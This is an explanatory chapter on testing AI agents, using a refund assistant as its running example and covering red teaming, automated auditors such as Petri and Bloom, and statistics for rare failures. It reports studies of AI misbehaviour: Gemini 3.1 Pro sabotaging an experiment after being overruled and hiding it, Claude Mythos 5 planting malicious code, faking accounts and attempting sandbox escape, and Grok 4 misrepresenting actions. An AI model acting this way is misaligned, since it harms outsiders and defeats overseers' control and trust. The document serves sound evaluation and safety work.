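An agent that passes an edge-case test once may fail it on the next run, or when a customer words the request differently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both problems with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions consist of 136 originals and three close variants of each. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

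The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

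A model that answers a question correctly in five of six runs scores C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, on that question, where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one mistake in 24 runs lowers it from 100% to 33%. This strict measure suits tasks where every error costs money.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 in a row would be right only about 61% of the time. The actual average was much higher because the errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had just one troublesome question, so a team that tests only one wording could easily pick one of the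 three that work.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to an assistant that reads text. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but the study doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked them the same questions repeatedly. The shop can still use the study's design by writing each important test in four wordings and running each wording four times.

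### Language models as test writers

Writing four versions of hundreds of tests by hand is slow, so teams increasingly ask language models to do it. Several recent benchmarks depend on this, and their checks suggest that most of the tests are usable. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs from *AgentAbstain* and judged 94%, 96% and 98% of them to be well designed. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that 94% of a sample of 283 tasks were impossible. These tests had already been through automatic filters or a carefully designed process, so a team that simply asks a chatbot for 500 test cases should expect worse results.

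Varied tests are harder to generate than valid ones. A model can produce 500 refund requests that differ in names and products but all depend on whether the return is late. The team can check for this by labelling each test with the fact that decides the answer and counting the distinct labels. If 500 tests have only 12 deciding facts, most of them repeat the same ideas in different wordings. Software that deletes similar texts is a poor substitute, since two requests can differ only in a date and that date may decide the answer.

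*Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of how agents handle conflicting instructions, is an example of careful scenario generation. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios one at a time from a written guide, in batches of at most 50. Programs then checked for repeated wording and structure, missing fields, and tasks that gave one option away, and the researchers reviewed the results. For tests of autonomous vehicles and robots, Hodge and colleagues add feedback from simulation. One language model writes a scenario, another criticises it, and a simulator runs it. The system then writes either variations on the scenarios that caused trouble or new ones.

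Programs can remove some bad tests first, but people still need to screen the output. For their tasks based on larger, multi-file programs, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against a correct solution and an empty one. Neither solution should pass an impossible test, so they discarded the 3.4% to 8.8% of tests that either one passed. They could not check their simpler tasks this way because those had no standard solutions. The shop can similarly write a short script that takes the right action and another that takes a wrong one. A valid test should pass the first script and fail the second.

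A reviewer should then work out the correct outcome from the shop's policy before seeing the answer the model supplied. If the two disagree, either the test or the policy needs fixing. To check realism, the shop can mix generated messages with real ones and ask customer-service staff to pick out the generated ones. The staff may notice, for instance, that the invented customers always give their order number in the first message.

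### When the test is wrong

A small share of invalid tests can account for most of the failures. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tests and 50 of them have the wrong expected answer. The assistant being tested makes mistakes on 4% of the other 950, which gives 38 real failures. It also fails all 50 invalid tests because it answers them correctly. Errors in the tests therefore cause 50 of the 88 failures, or 57%.

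Keeping only the tests that a system fails, which is a natural way to collect hard cases, makes this worse. That may be one reason Kelly and colleagues had to discard so many questions. After removing those that people found hard, they had 251 families of questions left, and they cut 115 of these after a closer audit found problems such as ambiguity and wrong reference answers.

Changing a working system to pass an invalid test can damage it. If a generated test wrongly expects a refund on day 31 and the team adjusts the assistant's instructions until the test passes, the shop will start refunding late returns. So a person should read every failed test before anyone changes the assistant. They should also read a sample of the passed tests, because a test that accepts any polite reply will pass even when the reply is wrong.

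Some tests are valid but contain cues that reveal the expected answer. If the customer in every impossible task writes "I know this is unusual", the assistant may stop each time without using the order record. The team can check for this by keeping the wording and making the task possible. If the assistant still refuses to pay, it was probably reacting to the phrase.

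## Adversarial testing

A customer who wants a refund the shop doesn't owe can keep trying different stories until one works. Suppose each attempt to get a late return refunded has a 1% chance of success. A random sample of 200 conversations might include two such attempts, so the team would almost certainly see no failure. But a customer who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then repeat whatever worked or post it online.

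Adversarial testing imitates a customer who is determined to get a refund they aren't owed. Testers choose each attempt based on earlier ones and drop approaches that don't work, so they find failures that random sampling would miss. For the same reason, their success rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. If testers get a wrongful refund in 30 of 100 conversations, the shop knows that a determined customer can get one within a few tries, but it can't infer that 30% of its refunds will be wrong.

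Testers may pose as malicious users, but with agents they often build a situation that could lead the model itself to misbehave, such as a task it cannot finish without breaking a rule.

### Searching for wrongful refunds

Testers told to "try to break the assistant" cannot tell whether they have succeeded. The team should name an actor and a harm, such as a logged-in customer who gets a refund that the policy does not allow. A thief using someone else's account is a different actor and needs a separate test.

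The team then decides how much access and time the testers get. Suppose two testers get the chat window, a few real orders and two days each, enough for about 300 conversations. They can't see the assistant's instructions, because customers can't either. The team also decides which safeguards stay on. It can keep the payment service's $200 cap to test the product, or remove it to see how far the model would go on its own.

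The testers first try several approaches, such as stating false facts, claiming authority and persisting after a refusal, then spend more time on any that partly work. Suppose 19 conversations look like successes, but the payment record shows that in seven of them the assistant promised a refund without paying it, which is a different failure. The testers repeat the other 12 ten times each in fresh sessions to see how reliably they work. Even an approach that works one time in ten matters, because a customer can keep trying.

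Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed a similar routine with AI agents in simulated workplaces. They varied scenarios until a model did something harmful, read the transcripts by hand, and ran the final version 20 times on each model. In one scenario, the project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. With only 20 runs, 11 cases of hiding it are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they tuned the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might do as badly in a scenario tuned to it.

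Similar failures found in adversarial testing usually share a few causes. For example, if an assistant wrongly grants twelve refunds, it might have accepted a false delivery date in nine cases and applied a supervisor's approval of one order to a different order in the other three. Testers can check a suspected cause by changing only that detail and seeing whether the failure goes away.

Anthropic researchers replayed key moments from a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a test. In the replays, the model continued to engage with the company's website about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%). A notice prohibiting access cut it to 23%, and a firmer prohibition in the user's instructions cut it to zero. The model therefore seems to have acted because it believed it had permission, so training it to recognise real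 companies would have addressed the wrong cause.

### Experts, outsiders and automated auditors

The shop's fraud staff know which lies customers tell and which ones cost the most. Experts can also notice failures that others would overlook. The radiologist, for example, saw that a model was missing patients without chest drains. But experts' time is expensive, and the fraud staff may focus on the kinds of fraud they already know.

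Outside testers bring their own tasks and equipment, so they can expose failures that occur only under conditions the developer never set up. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was measuring models' hacking ability when some agents acted outside the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

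According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. These conditions seem to have exposed behaviour that UK AISI was not looking for and that Anthropic's own audit had missed. However, the discovery came through an incident involving real people.

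External testers often have little access or time. For its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) could send the model requests and received a little extra information from Anthropic. METR ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

An automated auditor is a language model that plays the user and, if necessary, simulates the tools. It takes the least staff time per conversation. Anthropic says its Petri tool lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on effort. The auditor can try the idea in hundreds of versions, but its instructions determine where it searches, and somebody still has to read the important transcripts. The shop could have its fraud staff write the situations, use an auditor to generate variations, and ask an outsider to test the system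 from scratch before launch.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri is a tool for exploring how a model behaves. A researcher describes a situation in a short text called a seed. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Researchers ran each seed with two auditors and gave every transcript to three judges, so each target had 362 conversations and 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them.

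These scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds give a model a chance to misbehave. Removing half the seeds about deception would lower the deception scores without making any model more honest. Making the tests more realistic can have a similar effect. When researchers made the temptations less obvious, some models took fewer drastic actions, probably because they didn't notice them.

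Version 3.0, released later in 2026, separates the auditor from the target so that users can adapt each one. Anthropic has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' add-on *Dish* runs the target inside the software people use it with, currently three coding agents. The target then receives its real instructions and tool definitions, but the auditor still simulates most of the tools' responses. If the shop built something similar, the auditor might produce order records that the real database could never return.

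*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one chosen behaviour, such as flattery. A model analyses the behaviour and writes scenarios that might bring it out. An auditor acts out each scenario, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The study tested 16 models for four behaviours, with 300 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. Designing and generating the four tests took only a few days.

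To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. The tenth was told to promote itself, which the ordinary model did about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores also depended heavily on the auditor. One odd behaviour raised the average score by about six points with other auditors but by only one point with GPT-5, so a low score can mean that the auditor was weak.

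The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri and can add variations to each scenario, such as emotional pressure or a change of name. Five scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests, counting the originals. The shop could use Petri Bloom to measure how often the assistant gives in to insistent customers, a problem the shop's reviewers noticed in the trial.

### Re-creating the Claude incidents

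After Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed, Anthropic simulated these and similar incidents using its internal auditing software, which is related to Petri but more complex. It published the results in September 2026.

| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking exercise whose only solution is out of bounds | A severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
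| A task that is impossible inside a sandbox, a closed environment | An attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| A simplified copy of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | An attack on the simulated site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the hacking exercise come from 150 runs. A run counted if it included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

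Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape in the sandbox scenario, but in its own chart the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate, 70%. The zeros in the last row are informative because the test can detect the behaviour when it is present. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

### Why 82% is not a forecast

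The rate of harm in use depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how often the model does harm in them. The hacking exercise measures only the second. At a rate of 82%, Mythos 5 would do harm in about eight of every 100,000 tasks if one task in 10,000 put it in a comparable situation, and in about 800 if one task in 100 did. Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise.

The 82% is also probably too high for a typical situation of this kind because the auditor, unlike a fixed test, keeps trying to bring out bad behaviour by adapting to the model's replies.

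The models were also right that the setting was simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Some clues may have been easy to spot because a language model had written the supposedly human messages. A model that attacks only what it correctly recognises as a simulation might behave better in a real setting.

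But Mythos 5 had given the same explanation when it attacked real systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran their own simulations of the UK AISI incident. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for deciding whether to trust a model with risky tools, though the rates of attack in simulations are still not forecasts of real attacks.

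The rates are better evidence for comparing models, but only within limits. The gap between 82% and about 30% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 31% and 33% is too small to show a difference between models. Even a large gap may not carry over to other situations. When Anthropic replayed one decision from the real Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. When it replayed a decision from another incident, involving an internal research model, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

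### Repairs that fit only the test

A team can make a failure disappear from its tests without removing the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and studied this problem with fictional dilemmas in which a model could get its way by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
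|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model with some of this training, almost never chose blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A model trained on advice conversations, which looked far less like the test, did best overall in a separate audit.

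A narrow repair can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because the problem remains but the test no longer detects it. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one trick. Broader repairs are also possible. When Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix ten alignment failures, the best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the search, including Petri.

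Testers got nine refunds by giving the assistant false delivery dates. To prevent this, the payment software could take the delivery date from the carrier's record and reject late claims itself. This would be safer than adding the testers' exact stories to the assistant's instructions as examples to refuse, because the assistant would then pass a repeat of the same conversations but might still approve a refund when someone tells a new story.

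The retest should use variants that the people making the repair have not seen. Testers can set aside some of the successful conversations before the repair and write new ones afterwards. They should also include cases where an honest customer's tracking record is wrong, because a repair that rejects every disputed date would create a new failure.

### What the testers have to write down

Critics can fairly complain that red teaming reassures people without telling them what the testers covered. A company may announce that experts attacked its system for two weeks and that it fixed what they found. Readers can't tell whether the experts tried one kind of attack or fifty, or whether they tested the version customers will use. A useful record for the refund assistant would look more like this.

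| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and harm | A logged-in customer gets a refund that the policy does not allow |
| System | The launch version, with its live instructions and the $200 cap |
| Access and effort | Chat window only; two testers, 32 hours, 300 conversations |
| Approaches | Six, with 50 conversations each |
| Test of success | The payment record shows a wrongful refund |
| Findings | 12 wrongful refunds from two causes; seven false promises |
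| Repair and retest | The change made for each cause, and results on new variants and honest customers |
| Not tried | Account thieves, languages other than English, attacks spread over several days |

The number of approaches matters as much as the number of conversations, because 300 conversations could be 300 wordings of one idea. If the fraud staff had listed ten approaches beforehand, the six in the table would cover 60% of them.

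The record of an automated audit also needs to include the auditor, the judge and their instructions. Meridian Labs asks users to cite Bloom results with the full configuration, because a different configuration produces different tests. Lynch and colleagues published all their transcripts, so readers can check the judge's decisions. The shop shouldn't publish working ways to cheat it, but whoever approves the launch should be able to read them.

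The last row is the easiest to leave out. METR's statement that its tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities is a good example of what to write there. No team tries everything, so a blank in that row should make readers suspicious.

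## How much testing is needed to find rare failures

Suppose the shop has fixed the failures its testers found. It runs the assistant on 3,000 new test conversations, randomly sampled to match what customers write, and sees no failures. The true failure rate is probably not zero. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations, a sample this size has a 74% chance of containing no failures. But the clean result puts an upper limit on the rate.

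### The rule of three

If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, because at any higher rate more than 95% of test runs of this size would contain a failure. A shop with 50,000 conversations a month therefore can't rule out about 50 failures a month, though the actual number may be lower.

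The number of tests needed grows quickly as the limit falls. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests. The table adds a row for the shop's owner, who will accept ten wrong refunds a month.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 |
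| 1 in 5,000 (the owner's limit) | 14,978 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 0.5 |

Of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined, seven have enough prompts for the first row and none has enough for the second.

A team can still show that the failure rate is below a given limit if a few tests fail, but it needs more tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For the shop, one failure in 3,000 tests would raise the 95% limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or 79 failures a month. The team can't fix that failure and then claim 3,000 clean tests, because the other 2,999 results came from the old version.

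Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes more tests than putting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new version has halved a 1% failure rate.

### Why road miles were not enough

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem early. Fortune (2016) reported that 32,028 people died on US roads in 2013 over about 3 trillion miles of driving, or one death per 94 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

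In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that demonstrating the reliability of autonomous vehicles would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what a developer wanted to show. Even under aggressive assumptions, existing fleets would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, so developers also needed other methods.

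Counting something more common than deaths reduces the number of miles needed. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, proposed counting crashes. He read RAND's graph as requiring only about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone. Counting crashes works if an automated car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's, but a million miles is too few to test that.

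The shop could similarly count refunds that the assistant attempts and the payment service blocks. If the service blocks 20 attempts for every wrong payment that goes through, the shop can detect a change in the assistant's behaviour much sooner than by counting wrong payments. But the ratio may change when the shop changes the model, so the count can't replace measuring actual losses.

### What breaks the calculation

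The rule of three takes four things for granted, and any of them can fail without leaving a trace in the result.

*The tests are nearly duplicates.* Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 300 situations in ten wordings each. If the assistant handles one wording, it will probably handle the other nine, so they add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect:

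1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tests per group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.19%, or 95 failures a month. With ρ at 1, they are equivalent to 300, and the limit is 1%. Kaur notes that using the corrected number in the rule of three is only an approximation.

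*The tests do not match real use.* A clean result covers only the kinds of conversation the team sampled. If none of the tests concern orders paid in instalments, the assistant could fail on all 1,000 of them each month without contradicting the result. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as much as they resembled the real messages. The test prompts were written to imitate attackers, so a clean score on them gives no upper limit on failures in ordinary use.

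*The grader misses failures.* If the grader catches 80% of failures, 3,000 tests count as only 2,400, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The team can measure how many failures the grader catches by planting conversations with known failures among the tests. If the grader always misses one type of failure, such as a false promise of a refund, more tests will not reveal it.

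The last problem is *repeated tuning* against one test set, which can make a system look more reliable even if none of the changes improve it. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The team therefore needs to test the final version on cases it didn't use for tuning.

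Readers outside the team often lack the numbers needed for this calculation. A published failure rate of 0% could mean no failures in 50 tests, or four failures in 1,000 tests after rounding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a rate of 0% reported without a count or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

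A failure count can also use the wrong unit. The report on Anthropic's Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the researchers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users are affected by individual responses, but Kaur could not work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

### Succeeding every time

Suppose the assistant answers a certain request correctly 90% of the time, and eight customers make that request. If the answers are independent, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

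An assistant that averages 90% over many different requests could always fail on the same 10%, since errors can be concentrated on certain questions, as they were in *Humanity's First Exam*. The team has to repeat each test to find out whether it does.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. In many of the tasks, an agent had to serve a simulated customer, for example by refunding part of an order, and a program checked the resulting records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have completed about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times. All of its failures were in the 52.5% of tasks that it did not complete every time, and it succeeded in about 36% of runs on those tasks.

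The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs, but it passed only 10.9% of tasks on every run and failed 10.7% on every run. Its result varied on the remaining 78%, so a team using Qwen learns very little from seeing a task pass once. A team using Opus 5 should look for what the hard tasks have in common.

Repeating a test shows how consistent an agent is, but it is a poor way to enlarge a test set. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Differences between tasks still explained most of the variation in scores (ρ = 0.78). That gives a design effect of 4.1 for five runs, so five runs of one task give about as much information as single runs of 1.2 different tasks. To estimate an overall failure rate, the shop should spend its budget on new conversations.

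### Learning more from each test

When a team samples test conversations at random, the assistant handles most of them easily. In *stratified sampling*, the team instead divides conversations into groups, tests the risky groups more heavily, and weights each group's result by its share of real use.

Suppose again that the assistant fails on half of instalment orders (2% of conversations) and on 1% of everything else. The team tests 100 instalment orders and 900 other conversations, and sees 50 failures in the first group and nine in the second. The raw failure rate is 5.9%, but weighting each group's rate by its share of conversations gives 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2%. A simple random sample would need about 1,700 tests to be equally precise. To use this method, the team must know the groups and their shares of conversations.

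Teams can also break a rare failure into steps and measure how often each one happens. Suppose live records show that the order database is out of date in 1% of conversations. The team runs 500 tests with an out-of-date record in every one, and the assistant makes a duplicate payment in ten of them. The estimated failure rate is 1% × 2%, or one in 5,000 conversations. If the team had tested 500 random conversations instead, it would have had a 90% chance of missing the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers a more general version, which multiplies the chances of moving from each level of a risk score to the next.

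Attacks by skilled testers can also provide strong evidence if the team knows how good the testers are. Suppose they succeed in 90% of campaigns against a deliberately weakened assistant and in 10% against an acceptable one. If one campaign against the launch version fails, the odds that this version is as bad as the weakened one fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, each campaign counts as one test, even if it contains 100 messages, because the testers base each message on the last reply.

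### Importance sampling

Importance sampling goes further than stratified sampling by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular message. They create an altered version of the model that misbehaves more, by adding a pattern to its internal activity as it writes. They then sample k replies from the altered version and calculate:

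estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k replies

For each reply x, h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives that reply with probability p(x), and the altered version gives it with probability q(x). The weight p(x)/q(x) is less than 1 for replies that the altered version gives more often than the original does.

Suppose the refund assistant has two ways of wrongly approving a certain request.

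| Wrongful reply | Chance in the original | Chance in the altered version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim of a supervisor's approval | 0.0008 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Accepts a false delivery date | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The true failure rate is 0.001, so 500 replies from the original model have a 61% chance of containing no failure. The altered version should produce about 80 replies of the first type, which add 80 × 0.005/500 = 0.0008 to the estimate. But the false delivery date also has a 61% chance of never coming up in its 500 replies, which leaves the estimate at about 0.0008. If it comes up once, the estimate rises to 0.0012. The method is right on average, but it can mislead when the altered version rarely produces one of the original's types of failure.

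Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of requests, but 74% of requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful reply, so it does not show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures.

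Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the risk. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million, but for one of 25 rewordings it was 28%. A precise estimate for one message is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which the shop's supplier may not provide, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies, not whole conversations.

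### Forecasting from the worst cases

All of these methods require the failure to occur during testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability that each test message produces the bad behaviour, then extends the trend among the ten riskiest messages to a much larger number of messages.

To make the trend a straight line, they convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ, they fit:

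ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n messages, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

This example uses two points instead of ten. Among 1,000 test messages to the refund assistant, the riskiest has a 1% (10⁻²) chance of getting a wrongful refund, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. Going from one message in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase cuts the exponent by a third of its remaining size. The riskiest of 10,000 messages would have a probability of 10⁻¹·³³, or about 5%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%, which would give the shop a reason to act before it had seen a wrongful refund.

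Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and used sets of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were much further off, mostly for tiny probabilities. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

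Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't what developers care about. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word from the instructions, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors.

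Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risk among 70% of their 7,725 reworded requests from the risks of the other 30%. This was an easy test, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real messages that a chatbot dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes, which is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. They used only 44 messages for each forecast, fewer than Jones and colleagues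 ever used, so larger test sets might give better forecasts.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of message that will turn out worst. Suppose one message in 5,000 comes from an account thief. A test set of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none, while a month of 50,000 would contain about ten. The risks of honest customers' messages don't show how the assistant treats thieves, however the line is drawn.

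Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, as can happen with any test when a model is repaired to pass it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What has to be true | When to use it |
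|---|---|---|
| Random tests and the rule of three | Tests are independent and match real use, and the grader catches every failure | For an overall limit, as low as the budget allows |
| Stratified sampling | The team knows the risky groups and how common each is | For known trouble spots that few customers reach |
| Importance sampling | The altered version often produces every important kind of failure, and the team can calculate both probabilities | For rare replies to known messages, with access to the weights |
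| Forecasting from the worst cases | The trend continues, and the tests include every important kind of message | For an early warning at volumes too large to test |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that the main danger of statistical certificates for agents is that people will treat them as unconditional. The shop should therefore write the assumptions next to the result and check the ones it can. For example, replaying past conversations can make the tests more representative.

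To check whether the refund assistant stays within the owner's limit of one wrong refund in 5,000, the team could start with 15,000 varied conversations, weighted towards real use. A program can compare the payments with the correct amounts, so the cost is mostly computing. The team could run another 1,000 tests on instalments, out-of-date records and other known dangers. Forecasting would require running each message many times to estimate its risk, though Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on messages that look safe.

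Sometimes the required number of tests is too large to run. Kaur argues that developers should then stop enlarging the test set and look for other evidence. Since testing can't show that the assistant will never issue a $5,000 refund, the shop can instead show that the payment service rejects any refund above $200.

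## Simulating real use before release

The shop can make its tests more realistic by reusing past customer conversations. Suppose it wants to move a refund assistant that is already in use to a newer language model. The shop can give the new model last month's messages and see what it would have done, without sending anything to customers.

In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a forecasting method based on this idea. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) divides the method into five steps.

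1. Pick user messages at random from recent use of the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in software as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
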